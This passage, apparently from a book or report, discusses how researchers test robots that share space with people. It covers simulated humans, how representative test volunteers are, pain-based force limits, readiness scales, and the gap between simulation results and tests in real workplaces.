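The GenPHRI volunteers wanted the robot to succeed, but some of the people in *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) get in its way. *HRIBench* is a simulated test with 13 tasks and over 650 episodes, in which the person has one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do by demonstration or gesture. A collaborator works on the same object as the robot, for example by handing it over. An intruder disrupts the task, and the robot has to stay safe, reject the interference and recover.

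The researchers took three existing robot-learning models, trained them further on 50 simulated examples of each task, and tested them on ten held-out examples. The safety score in the table combines several measures, including how often the robot avoided collisions and how well it handled disruption.

| Person's role | Best success rate | Best safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.53 | 0.99 |
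| Collaborator | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Intruder | 0.10 | 0.74 |

All three models scored 0.10 with an intruder. They still performed the steps of the task in the right order, but this was part of the problem because they often continued with the original plan after the person had intervened. As a result, they came unsafely close to the person or left the task in a state from which they didn't recover. At the packing station, the equivalent would be an arm that keeps delivering parts while a colleague leans across the bench.

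The researchers fixed the schedule of the intruder's movements in advance, without reference to the policy under test. The comparison is fair because every robot faces the same interference, but the simulated person never reacts to the robot. A real colleague who saw the arm still coming might jump back and avoid a collision, or lunge to rescue a falling part and cause one. The figure of 0.10 is good evidence that these policies handle interruption badly, but it can't be converted into an injury rate.

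The simulated people may also have moved more precisely than real people do. A model generated their movements from written descriptions, and only 786 of the 2,000 episodes passed the researchers' automatic and manual checks. Some checks removed obvious faults, such as a body passing through an object. Others removed episodes in which the person's joints missed a target region, for instance when the person pointed inaccurately, but people in a warehouse also point vaguely and hold parts out too low.

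Liu and colleagues warn that the benchmark "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation". They explain that simulated people can't fully reproduce the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour, and that the benchmark detects contact by how close a hand is to an object, without detailed physics. The warning applies to high and low scores alike. A safety score of 1.00 with a collaborator means the robot met the benchmark's conditions for keeping clear of a simulated body.

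The same simulated people were more useful for training. On a small real arm, one of the models succeeded in three of 30 trials after training on 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks. When the researchers trained it on matching simulated episodes before the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13. In the task with an intruder, its successes rose from none to four in ten trials. Training with imperfect simulated people can evidently help a robot work with real ones, although this robot still failed in most trials.

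### Ten trials with a person

The MATE project tested a policy with a simulated partner and with a human one. In the task, the partner puts a bottle down at an intermediate point, and the robot then walks up, grasps it, carries it to its destination and puts it down. In simulation, the partner was a second humanoid that followed recordings of human operators, and the policy succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the real world, a person put the bottle down, with some natural variation in position and timing, and the policy succeeded in seven of ten.

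Ten trials with each partner are too few to show that replacing the robot partner with a human one lowered the success rate. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and seven in ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 80% with both partners, two sets of ten trials would differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 70%, the researchers would have needed about 60 trials with each partner.

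More trials of the same kind wouldn't isolate the effect of the person either, because the robot's body, its cameras and the bottle all went from simulated to real at the same time as the partner. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to perception, the shape of objects and the physics of contact. The person also only put down a bottle and stepped away, so the robot had little to adapt to, and the two never held the bottle together.

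A direct handover would have been a harder test. In simulation, the project's most successful policy received the bottle from its partner in six of ten attempts and placed it correctly in only two. The trials with a person are still useful evidence that a policy trained entirely in simulation can cope with ordinary variation in where and when someone leaves an object, but they do not show that it can share a workspace safely.

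### Alternating between simulation and people

Google Research's *Table Tennis* (2022) describes simulating people as a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers need a simulated person to train a good policy, but to build one they need recordings of how people behave with the robot, and they can't make those recordings until they have a reasonably good policy.

*i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2022) got around this by starting with a crude model of a table-tennis player and improving it in rounds. The model consisted of only 16 numbers describing the range of balls a player hits. The researchers trained a policy against it in simulation, had the real arm rally with a person, updated the numbers from the person's shots, and trained the policy again. As the robot improved, the rallies grew longer and included shots that the person would never have played against the earlier robot.

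The aim was to keep a cooperative rally going as long as possible. With four of the five players, rallies were 70% to 175% longer than with a policy that had trained in simulation once and then practised on the real robot. The exception was an advanced player. Four of the five players were authors of the paper, so the result shows that the cycle can work with people who know the robot well, but not how well it would work with strangers. In the longest rally that Google Research describes, the robot and an amateur player exchanged 340 hits in just over four minutes.

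Later projects applied the same idea to competitive play. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, started with a small set of balls recorded in play between people. They trained the robot on these in simulation, let it play people, added the new balls to the set and repeated the cycle. They explain that the balls in competitive play are very different from the full range of physically possible balls, so an engineer can't just sample that range at random. The robot then played 29 matches against people it had never played before and won 13. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced. The researchers had been unable to train a special skill for fast balls, partly because they had recorded too few.

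Sony's table tennis robot Ace, an arm with nine cameras (Fortune, *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026), has since reached professional level. According to Sony AI, its simulated training starts from moments in recorded human play. In matches in April 2025, it could beat elite players but not professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the team then retrained it on shots from those matches and from further trials against professionals. Between February and April 2026, it won matches against seven of eight professionals. The team had also enlarged the network, fitted stronger motors and sped up ball detection, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new recordings alone.

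But the old recordings clearly didn't match the professionals, who hit the ball about as fast as the earlier players but with substantially more spin. Sony AI concludes that the robot has to play progressively stronger people to gather experience of how they play. People may also play differently against a machine. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, said she normally exploits an opponent's emotions but couldn't do so with a robot. Recordings of two people playing each other would include such tactics but not whatever people do instead against a robot.

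In table tennis, researchers can let people play against an early version of a policy because a bad one usually just loses a point. At the packing station, an early version could injure someone. The firm could start with the arm at 0.25 metres per second, record how packers behave, update the simulated packer and retrain the policy. But packers may behave differently beside a faster arm, so the firm has to raise the speed in steps, with the conventional safety layer active, and make new recordings at each step.

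The cycle is also useful only if the changes get smaller each round. If the share of early grabs changes by eight percentage points after the first retraining, four after the second and two after the third, the simulated packer is catching up with the real ones. If each new policy leads packers to invent a new shortcut, the firm will always be testing its robot against outdated habits. The table tennis research is somewhat reassuring, since several rounds of play produced steadily better robots, but the researchers measured success at the game, not the rate of rare and dangerous movements.

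### Situations too dangerous for volunteers

The best argument for simulated people is that a tester can put them in danger. Nobody can ask a volunteer to trip and fall head first towards a moving arm, and real falls are too rare to wait for and might injure someone. A simulator can produce a thousand falls overnight, with tall and short people, from every side of the bench. It can also repeat exactly the same fall with a new version of the policy, which no human could do.

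Simulated people are especially useful for finding faults. If the arm strikes a simulated packer making a movement a real person could make, the engineers have found something to investigate, even if they don't know how often people move that way.

Instead of predicting behaviour, a tester can sometimes assume the worst case. The calculation of the packing arm's slowing distance, for example, assumes that the hand moves straight towards the arm. If the engineers assumed a hand speed of 2.5 metres per second, to allow for almost anyone hurrying, the distance for the faster arm would grow from 1.1 to about 1.45 metres. The arm would then slow down much more often, and the firm would lose some of the output it had hoped to gain. The assumption also wouldn't protect people the camera can't see, such as a colleague who leans out from behind a stack of cartons half a metre from the arm.

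Estimating how often accidents will happen is much harder, because the simulation must include careful reaches, early grabs and falls in the right proportions, and the right reactions to each. A run of 100,000 simulated handovers without a fast contact is reassuring only if the simulated packers grab early as often as real ones do.

People are hardest to simulate in the situations where simulated people are most useful. Engineers can check an ordinary simulated reach against thousands of recordings, but they have almost no data on how someone moves in the half second after a robot arm brushes their face, because acted collisions like those in LiHRA lack the surprise. Near misses in the warehouse are probably the best available evidence, since the people in them are really startled and usually unharmed. The firm could save the camera images from the seconds around every sudden stop and compare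 the packers' movements with those of simulated packers in the same position.

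## User types and the people who take part in tests

A test with real people is good evidence of safety only if those people resemble the eventual users in the ways that affect risk. Ten people took parts from the packing arm in the laboratory test, so nobody had to guess how a person would move, but those ten were the engineers who had built the arm.

### What makes a user type

A user type is a group of people who differ from other users in body, ability, training, experience or role in ways that affect safety. Whether a difference matters depends on the robot and the task. Left-handed packers are a user type if they have to reach across the robot arm's path and right-handed packers don't. They are not a separate user type if the parts arrive in the middle of the bench and both hands take the same route.

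Body size can change which part of a person the robot hits. An arm that passes 1.45 metres above the floor is at shoulder height for a packer 1.8 metres tall and at face height for one 1.55 metres tall. Differences in ability affect how well someone can avoid or escape contact. A packer with a stiff shoulder pulls back more slowly, and one with poor hearing may miss a warning tone. The robot's sensors may also work less well for some groups, just as the pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. Training matters because someone who has never learned what a pause in the arm's motion means has to guess.

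A person's role determines where they stand and what they do near the robot. An operator takes parts from the front of the arm, while a maintenance worker may lean into its workspace to free a jam. A passer-by may not know that the arm can move. People can also change roles briefly. A packer who reaches in to free a crushed carton is doing a maintenance worker's job, probably without the training.

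In healthcare, one robot often has two very different users, a therapist and a patient. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) compares the therapist to a factory worker, who stands close to the robot and at most touches it with the hands. The patient is usually strapped to it and can't step away. Illness can also alter how a patient feels pain, or suddenly restrict a movement. Another hazard is the fit between the body and an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the body. The axis of a human knee shifts as the knee bends, but most exoskeletons have a simple hinge there, so the hinge and the knee go out of line at every step.

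### Why experienced workers may take more risks

People who have worked with a robot for months know how it usually behaves, which helps them keep out of its way, but they may also stop watching it. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022), a review of 61 papers, reports that as people come to trust a robot, they tend to give it more tasks and supervise it less. It also cites evidence that people supervise a robot less well when it is more reliable.

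People can pay less attention to a robot as it becomes safer, and this can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a packing arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 handovers, and packers notice and pull back nine times in ten, so one handover in 10,000 ends badly. A better version makes such a movement only once in 5,000 handovers, but packers have stopped expecting it and notice only half the time, so one handover in 10,000 still ends badly.

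Experienced packers may also find shortcuts. A packer who has seen the arm slow for their hand every day for six months may reach past it for the tape to save a second, trusting it to slow again. If the detector misses the hand, the arm could hit it. New packers are less likely to try this, so a test with newcomers would show few such reaches.

A single session is too short to show how trust will develop. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took apart vehicle batteries with a virtual cobot in a mixed-reality laboratory. Their trust fell more sharply than it had risen, and the factors related to it changed as they gained experience with the robot. The experiment measured trust but not risk-taking. Most researchers in this field rely on questionnaires, so there is less evidence about the shortcuts people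 take than about their attitudes. The firm could collect its own evidence by counting how often packers reach past the moving arm in their first week and again after six months.

### Who takes part in experiments

Published experiments have few participants, and they are mostly young. In the papers that Hopko and colleagues reviewed, the average study had about 21 participants, excluding four much larger samples from surveys and conventions. The average age was 27, and the highest average age in any study was 42. Studies that reported the numbers of men and women had about 12 men and seven women on average.

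The papers often omitted participants' experience and training. Only 13 of the 61 stated whether participants had used a collaborative robot before, although nine others mentioned that their participants were engineering students or staff. Only 18 described how the researchers had trained participants, and in three of those the training was an overview or a video with no practice. If a paper reports that people stayed well clear of the robot but not whether they had used one before, a reader can't tell whether the result applies to a temporary worker or to someone with five years on the job.

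Hopko and colleagues searched for papers in April 2020, so their counts leave out later work. More recent studies are often no larger. In 2026, 12 volunteers tried GenPHRI's care robot, and all were 35 or younger. *Sensor-driven control strategies for post-stroke shoulder rehabilitation exoskeletons*, a 2025 review, lists devices that researchers had tested only on seven or ten healthy people, although the devices were meant for people recovering from strokes.

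### A small group with most of the misses

Suppose that 3% of packers wear a wrist splint. The detector misses 5% of their reaches and 0.1% of everyone else's. If all packers reach equally often, 100,000 reaches give the following result:

| | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Packers with a splint | 3,000 | 150 |
| Other packers | 97,000 | 97 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **247** |

The group with splints suffers about 61% of all misses, but the overall miss rate is only 0.25%.

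A random sample of 20 packers has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of including nobody with a splint. The firm would need a random sample of 99 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A convenience sample, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, can be worse. If only one student in 200 at a nearby university wears a splint, a sample of 20 students has a 90% chance of including none.

Even a test that includes one such person may not reveal the problem. If each participant reaches 25 times, someone with a splint has a 28% chance of completing the test without a miss. A test with 20 randomly chosen packers and 500 reaches therefore has about a 65% chance of showing no misses in this group, either because it includes nobody from the group or because those it includes have no misses. If the test does show a miss, the engineers may dismiss it as a fluke.

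Recruiting 20 people who wear splints would solve this, since 500 reaches from them should produce about 25 misses. But the firm can recruit this way only for groups it has thought of. A warehouse with 60 packers could invite them all to take part, which would bring in people with differences nobody had listed, although not the people it hires next year.

### An exoskeleton for people who were not in the test

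The people who test an exoskeleton can differ greatly from its intended users. Engineers often tune exoskeletons by measuring a person's energy use as they walk with many different settings, which can take hours. People with impaired movement might benefit most but are often least able to take part in such long sessions. Training the controller in simulation could avoid the need for them.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained three neural networks together for a hip exoskeleton. One made a simulated body copy recorded movements, another controlled the body's 208 muscles, and the third controlled the exoskeleton. The third network earned more reward if the muscles did less work while the body kept its balance and followed the recording. The recordings, each ten seconds long, showed one person walking, running and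 climbing stairs. To prepare the controller for other people, Luo and colleagues randomly varied the strength of the leg muscles during training, along with properties of the device such as its mass and friction.

Eight people then used the controller without further tuning. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, they used on average 24.3% less energy when walking, 13.1% less when running and 15.4% less when climbing stairs. Individual reductions ranged from 7.6% when running to 30.8% when walking. This is good evidence that a controller based on one person's movements can help other able-bodied people.

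Luo and colleagues write that the controller is "not directly applicable" to people with gait impairments or amputations, because their bodies move too differently. As a safeguard, the controller stops assisting and leaves the wearer in full control if the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50% from the recording. An able-bodied walker would probably notice only the extra effort. But a stroke survivor with a stiff hip might trigger the safeguard often, and someone who had come to depend on the assistance could stumble when it stopped. A test that measures the energy use of able-bodied people would not reveal this risk.

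According to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*, the team was already in the early stages of testing the method with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. Two years later, real tests of such controllers still lagged behind simulated ones. In *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) write that some researchers had trained controllers for impaired walking without validating them in the real world, while others had shown real benefits only in healthy people. Their own project has a similar gap. They simulated weakness by cutting the maximum activation of certain muscles on one side to 5% of normal, and the controller learned to give more help on that side, but the three people who wore the real device were healthy.

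Other researchers have used data from patients without putting a device on them. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation* (2026) describes a test on recordings of 50 stroke survivors. Pretraining in simulation reduced the error in following the target movement by about 20%, compared with training from scratch. The recordings capture how varied walking is after a stroke, but they can't show whether a patient would stiffen or lose balance when the exoskeleton pushes.

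In *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay (2026)*, able-bodied people imitated stroke survivors. They wore a brace that stiffened the right knee and timed each heel strike to a metronome so that their steps became uneven. Their step timing closely matched published measurements of stroke survivors. This is a reasonable test of whether a controller can follow an uneven walk, but the participants still had normal strength and sensation, so it can't show how a person with a weak leg would recover from a badly timed push.

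### Taking a learned controller to a patient

*Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (Weigend, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a different kind of learned controller on a patient. The network uses motion sensors on the leg to estimate the torque, or turning force, at the ankle, and the exoskeleton adds a proportion of that torque. The training data came from six people without impairments (average age 29) and four stroke survivors, all men (average age 55). The unimpaired group walked about 2,100 strides each and the stroke survivors about 330, partly because people tire quickly after a stroke.

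To see whether data from unimpaired people help, Weigend and colleagues trained networks with and without those data and tested each network on a stroke survivor left out of its training. They scored the estimates by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Networks trained on stroke data alone averaged 0.65. Pretraining on the unimpaired group raised this to 0.74 for a network that also learned to recognise when the foot was on the ground, but only to 0.66 for a simpler one. With four stroke survivors, this is suggestive evidence that data from unimpaired people can help. The researchers didn't test a network trained on unimpaired people alone, so we don't know how much worse it would have done.

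One stroke survivor then walked 159 strides on a treadmill with the device, wearing a ceiling-mounted harness in case of a fall. The estimated torque peaked within about 2% of a stride of the right moment, but the size of the push-off peak was less accurate. The researchers point out that commanding a fixed proportion of the estimated torque isn't ideal for someone with a weak ankle. Because this rule gives less help when the push is weaker, a controller could estimate the torque perfectly and still assist a patient badly.

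Differences between people matter even within a healthy group. Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, trained a controller intended to help older adults and people with neuromuscular impairments recover their balance. They tested it on five healthy people, and the benefit varied with body mass and with how each person normally recovered from a push. Both are likely to vary more among the intended users.

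### The volunteers behind the force limits

A conventional safety layer doesn't fully avoid these problems. A limit on force doesn't have to recognise anybody, but someone has to decide how much force is acceptable, and that decision depends on who took part in the measurements.

Limits on contact between robots and people usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that covers 29 places on the body. Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings*, trace these limits to tests on 100 healthy adults and note that the 2025 safety standard for robot applications, ISO 10218-2, builds on them. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, specify that those tests supplied the pressure limits for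 clamping by a fairly sharp part of the robot, and that the limits for blunt contact were preliminary estimates from the literature.

To replace those estimates, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. A machine pressed slowly on the skin, or a pendulum struck it at gradually increasing speed, until the person reported slight pain. Participants were of working age (16 to 67), and the researchers excluded anyone with a medical condition that could cause complications or bias the results. Doctors considered tests on the neck muscle too dangerous, so the proposed neck limits are estimates based on the temple.

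The proposed limits use the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as the clamping limits in ISO/TS 15066 do. This may sound cautious, but it means that about three quarters of the group would feel pain before the force reached the limit. Behrens and colleagues also assumed that 70% of the workers were men, who had higher thresholds in some parts of the body. Their fitted model makes it possible to calculate what share of each sex would feel pain from a blunt impact at the proposed limit:

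| Place struck | Proposed limit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad of the forefinger | 390 newtons | 75% | 75% |
| Palm | 330 newtons | 84% | 66% |
| Upper arm bone | 150 newtons | 91% | 59% |

The consequences are milder than these figures suggest, because pain normally starts at much lower forces than injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling from blunt contact starts at about three times the force that first causes pain. This gives healthy adults a useful margin between pain and injury.

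That margin may not exist for everyone. A person with fragile skin may bruise at a much lower force. Someone with nerve damage might report no pain until the force was already harmful, so repeating the experiment with such people could produce a higher limit when they need a lower one. Samarathunga and colleagues conclude that current thresholds don't adequately account for age, sex and physical condition and may fail to protect vulnerable people. They describe one project that used child-sized crash-test dummies to study injuries from robots, because researchers can't test painful impacts on children.

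Studies disagree about the pain thresholds for collisions with robots. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066. Differences between volunteers are one possible reason for such disagreements, but *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which describes a trial with 37 people, attributes the considerable variation between studies to differences in the contact conditions.

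### Which findings carry over

It is reasonable to start testing with whoever is available. Early tests usually check whether a machine works at all, and it would be wrong to ask a frail person to try a controller that might push the wrong way. Healthy volunteers can also take part for longer and provide more data. If each person tries two versions of a robot, many differences between people cancel out when the versions are compared. Luo and colleagues needed only eight participants to show that their method could work, because the effect was large and everyone benefited.

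A convenience sample is also useful for finding faults. If the packing arm hits one of the engineers who built it during an ordinary reach, it can hit a packer making the same reach. A test without a collision is weaker evidence that packers will be safe, because the engineers know when to wait for the arm.

A finding is more likely to carry over from one group of people to another if its cause lies in the machine. The delay in the camera's cable is the same whoever stands at the bench, as is the arm's braking time at a given speed and load. Findings about reaction time, attention, pain or strength depend on the person, so the firm needs evidence from each group likely to differ. The direction of an effect may carry over even if its size does not. An exoskeleton that saves healthy people energy might also save some stroke survivors energy, but the 24.3% saving measured in able-bodied walkers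 cannot be used to predict how much.

It is often hard to predict which differences between people will matter. Behrens and colleagues at first required at least 30% of their participants to be manual workers, but later dropped the rule, partly because including manual workers hadn't affected the results as expected. They also cite earlier studies in which age and body mass index had little or no effect on pain thresholds. That offers some reassurance to a firm whose packers are older than the volunteers, but only if the packers are also healthy. Sex made a clear difference at the upper arm but no detectable difference at the fingertip, so a factor can matter for one kind of contact and not for another.

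The firm can use its engineers for the first trials and then repeat them with packers, including temporary workers on a first shift and people who have used the arm for months. Maintenance workers need separate tests because they do different tasks near the arm. If the firm can't test a group, it could run the arm at 0.25 metres per second all day, but that still relies on a force limit that researchers derived from healthy volunteers.

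## Why many papers validate the technology and not its use

Even if packers rather than engineers took the parts, the firm's trials would take place in a laboratory, without the walkway or the stack of cartons. Much published research on learned robot behaviour has a similar limit. A typical paper shows that a method works, for instance that an arm trained in a new way hits fewer obstacles than one trained in an older way. Showing that the arm is safe in its operational context requires testing it on the actual task, in the actual place and with the people who will use it.

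### Two scales of readiness

Technology readiness levels rate a technology from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has been proven in use. Human readiness levels follow the same steps but rate how ready a system is for its intended users in its intended setting. The table condenses levels 4 to 9 from the Estonian Research Council's *Technology Readiness Levels* (2020), which uses the European Union's wording, and from *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* by Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield.

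| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Validation in a laboratory | Models, comparisons of designs and tests of parts of the task |
| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | Prototype trials in realistic simulations of parts of the task, with users from outside the design team |
| 6 | Demonstration in a relevant environment | Trials across the full range of tasks, in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting |
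| 7 | Prototype demonstration in the operational environment | Tests in the operational environment with representative users |
| 8 | Complete and qualified system | Tests of the finished system in real operations with representative users |
| 9 | Proven system in actual operation | Successful use, with systematic monitoring of people and system together |

A "relevant environment" can be a simulated one. The Canadian government's version of the scale, *Annex A* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes level 5 as testing in a simulated environment. The packing firm could therefore reach level 5 or 6 by testing in a laboratory copy of the bench, walkway and cartons, but level 7 requires testing in the warehouse.

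The two ratings can differ widely for the same robot. Suppose the firm's engineers test the arm in the warehouse at night, when the packers have gone home. The technology is at about level 7, but its human readiness is still at 4, because everyone who has used the arm helped to design it. HFES, the American professional society that publishes the standard for the human scale, says to start involving representative users by level 5 at the latest. Handley and colleagues treat a large lag in human readiness as a sign of increased risk to a project. They add that a lag can appear when an existing technology moves to a new context, as it would if the firm put its warehouse arm behind a shop counter.

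Neither scale measures safety directly. The levels describe where a test took place and who took part, not how often the system failed. A single quiet shift in the warehouse could count as a level 7 demonstration, but it would provide very little evidence of how rare fast contacts are.

### What the reviews counted

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scale to rate published work on robots that learn by trial and error. Level 0 means validation only in simulation, levels 1 and 2 laboratory tests, level 3 confined real-world conditions, level 4 diverse and representative real-world conditions, and level 5 a commercial product. The 2024 review looked for real-world successes, so its selection should overstate the field's progress. Even so, none of the 12 papers it discusses on human-robot interaction got beyond level 3. In contrast,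 several companies already use reinforcement learning in the four-legged robots they sell. The mechanics of walking are more stable and easier to simulate than people are. The ratings are rough, because many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

In *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems*, Khan, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed papers that apply generative AI (models that produce new data, such as synthetic movements or text) to safety in human-robot collaboration. They selected 103 studies from 1,134 records and report that 79 of them (77%) relied mainly on simulation.

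That figure is probably too high. Elsewhere, the review divides the same 103 studies into 24 with physical robots, 55 with simulations and 24 that proposed a framework without a quantitative test. The 79 seems to combine the last two groups, in which case about 53% of the studies relied on simulation and another 23% had no measurements. Either way, fewer than a quarter used a physical robot. Those experiments typically had 10 to 20 participants, who did assembly or pick-and-place tasks in a laboratory.

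The way the researchers selected papers also favours simulation, because a main use of generative models is creating artificial near misses for a simulator. The share may well be lower in collaboration research as a whole.

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed earlier research on robots that learn from human feedback, screening 199 records from one database and keeping 20 papers. Each paper had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the person, so the review can't show how common purely simulated studies are. It lists ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies whose participants did not represent the intended users. The feedback came from computer simulations or workplace mock-ups. Only four papers focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

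Neither of these reviews found much testing of finished systems with their intended users at work, although only one of them required studies to involve people. An experiment similar to the packing station has the same gap. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, describe a robot that learned to help a person with packaging. They say its developers did not test the trained policy in the real world or with anyone who was not in the training data.

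### A collision rate that fell to zero

*Multi-Level Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient reinforcement learning for safety-constrained trajectory optimization* (Ikramov and Ibrayev, October 2026) is a good example of what such research can establish. It describes a control system for a collaborative arm. A fixed program picks the next point on the route, and a learned policy proposes a movement towards it. A fixed safety layer then alters the proposal as little as possible so that the arm stays within its speed and joint limits and keeps a set distance from obstacles. If no movement satisfies the limits, the arm stops.

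In simulation, the plain learned policy collided in 3.6% of episodes. The rate fell to 2.4% with the route planner, 1.2% with a reward that penalised unsafe movements, 0.4% with the safety layer and zero with the complete system. The complete system also reached its goal in 98.7% of episodes, more often than any of the eight other methods in the comparison.

These results show only that the complete system avoided collisions better than the simpler versions did in that simulator, with those obstacles. This is plausible, since a layer that blocks movements towards known obstacles ought to prevent collisions. An engineer looking for a way to control an arm would have reason to try the system.

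The advantage might not reappear if someone repeated the training, because reinforcement learning can give different results from different random starting points and the researchers had kept only one training run for each method. They also had no record of how many episodes they used for testing, so a reader can't tell how high the true collision rate could be. Zero collisions in 100 episodes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, while zero in 10,000 would lower that limit to about 0.03%.

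The simulated collision rate also leaves out most of what makes people hard for a robot to work around. Some obstacles moved, but Ikramov and Ibrayev did not test different patterns of human motion, blocked sensors or network delays. The safety layer checks the arm's next position against the obstacles' current positions, so it can protect a moving hand only if the set distance also allows for how far the hand travels before the arm stops. At the packing station, a hand covers 0.56 metres while the arm reacts and slows down.

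The researchers then ran the system once on a real arm, for about ten seconds, and it went around the obstacles without touching them. Its path differed from the planned one by 18 millimetres on average and by up to 42, compared with an average path error of about 1 millimetre in simulation. The two averages may not measure exactly the same thing, but the difference matters because the real arm passed within 128 millimetres of an obstacle, and an error of 42 millimetres would use up about a third of that margin.

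This is laboratory work, at about level 4 on the technology scale. It has hardly begun on the human scale, because nobody worked beside the arm in the experiments. Ikramov and Ibrayev acknowledge that an evaluation without a recorded collision is neither a probabilistic safety guarantee nor a certification for work with people. The paper would give the packing firm a reason to try the method, but it would not reduce the number of tests the firm needs to run itself.

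### Why research stops there

The most defensible reason is the risk to volunteers. A policy that is still learning will make mistakes, and on a real arm those mistakes could injure someone. Researchers therefore train in simulation first, and many never reach the stage where testing with people would be reasonable.

Another reason is the human time that testing with people takes. A computer can run the firm's 100,000 simulated handovers overnight, but a packer would need 50 shifts to do as many. Tang and colleagues explain that collaborative tasks are especially expensive to study because a person has to stay attentive and respond physically the whole time. The projects they describe usually train the robot against a model of the person built from existing recordings. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers value learning methods that need little or no human involvement, which is sensible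 for a robot that walks or grasps but unhelpful for one that has to work with people.

Researchers may also be unable to get into a workplace. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a team from the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Germany reports that it struggled to find factories that would let it install a camera. Each company took a lot of persuading, partly because of worries about data protection, and only two agreed. Those two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change would require a new risk assessment. Non-disclosure agreements then kept the team from publishing its data in full.

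Publication incentives probably matter too, though there is less direct evidence about them. A new algorithm is a clear contribution if it beats existing ones under identical conditions, which a simulator provides cheaply. Ikramov and Ibrayev compared nine methods in simulation but report a measured trial of only one on a real arm. A month spent watching packers would produce findings about one warehouse, which a robotics journal might consider too specific.

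Researchers also have no agreed test. Khan and colleagues report that studies of generative AI in collaboration lack shared benchmarks and open data sets, so each one measures improvement against its own baseline. They cite reductions of 25% to 40% in predicted collisions. A 40% reduction could mean going from ten collisions to six per 1,000 handovers or per million, and only the second rate might be good enough for a warehouse. Safety standards could supply common targets, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that research has been slow to adopt them.

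### Is it enough to show feasibility?

Many researchers would argue that a paper only has to show that an idea can work, and that whoever turns it into a product should validate it. This is a strong argument, because the inventor of a better way to control a robot arm can't know what a buyer will use it for, and ISO ties validation to the application. Most ideas never become products, so testing each one in a workplace would waste money and expose people to needless risk.

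Laboratory conditions also help researchers find out why something works. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that earlier studies of feeding robots limited the types of food and the number of bites to isolate one component, such as how the fork picks up a piece. If the food, the lighting and the user all changed at once, nobody could tell which had caused a failure.

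But the argument assumes that someone else can do the validation. The company that makes an arm often doesn't know where it will be used. The buyer does, and so does the system integrator, the firm that installs the robot and builds the workstation around it. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of the reported implementation problems related directly to the risk assessment. The integrators found it time-consuming and largely subjective, and 66% said that safety-relevant data would help. The people expected to complete the validation therefore lack some of the evidence that research could provide.

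Firms also need to know exactly what the researchers did. A firm can build on a laboratory result if the paper gives the number of trials, the range of movements and the people involved, but it has to start again if the number of test episodes is missing.

Leaving tests of real use until the end can also make a design worse. Nanavati and colleagues planned from the start for users to adjust and take over their robot, but they underestimated how often users would need to until someone used it at home. If they had left those controls for a manufacturer to add, much of the software might have needed rebuilding.

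The defence is sound for an individual paper that claims only feasibility. It is much weaker for a whole field in which few people go on to validate the technology in use, and it doesn't cover a paper that calls a robot "safe" based on simulator results.

### A feeding robot at the table

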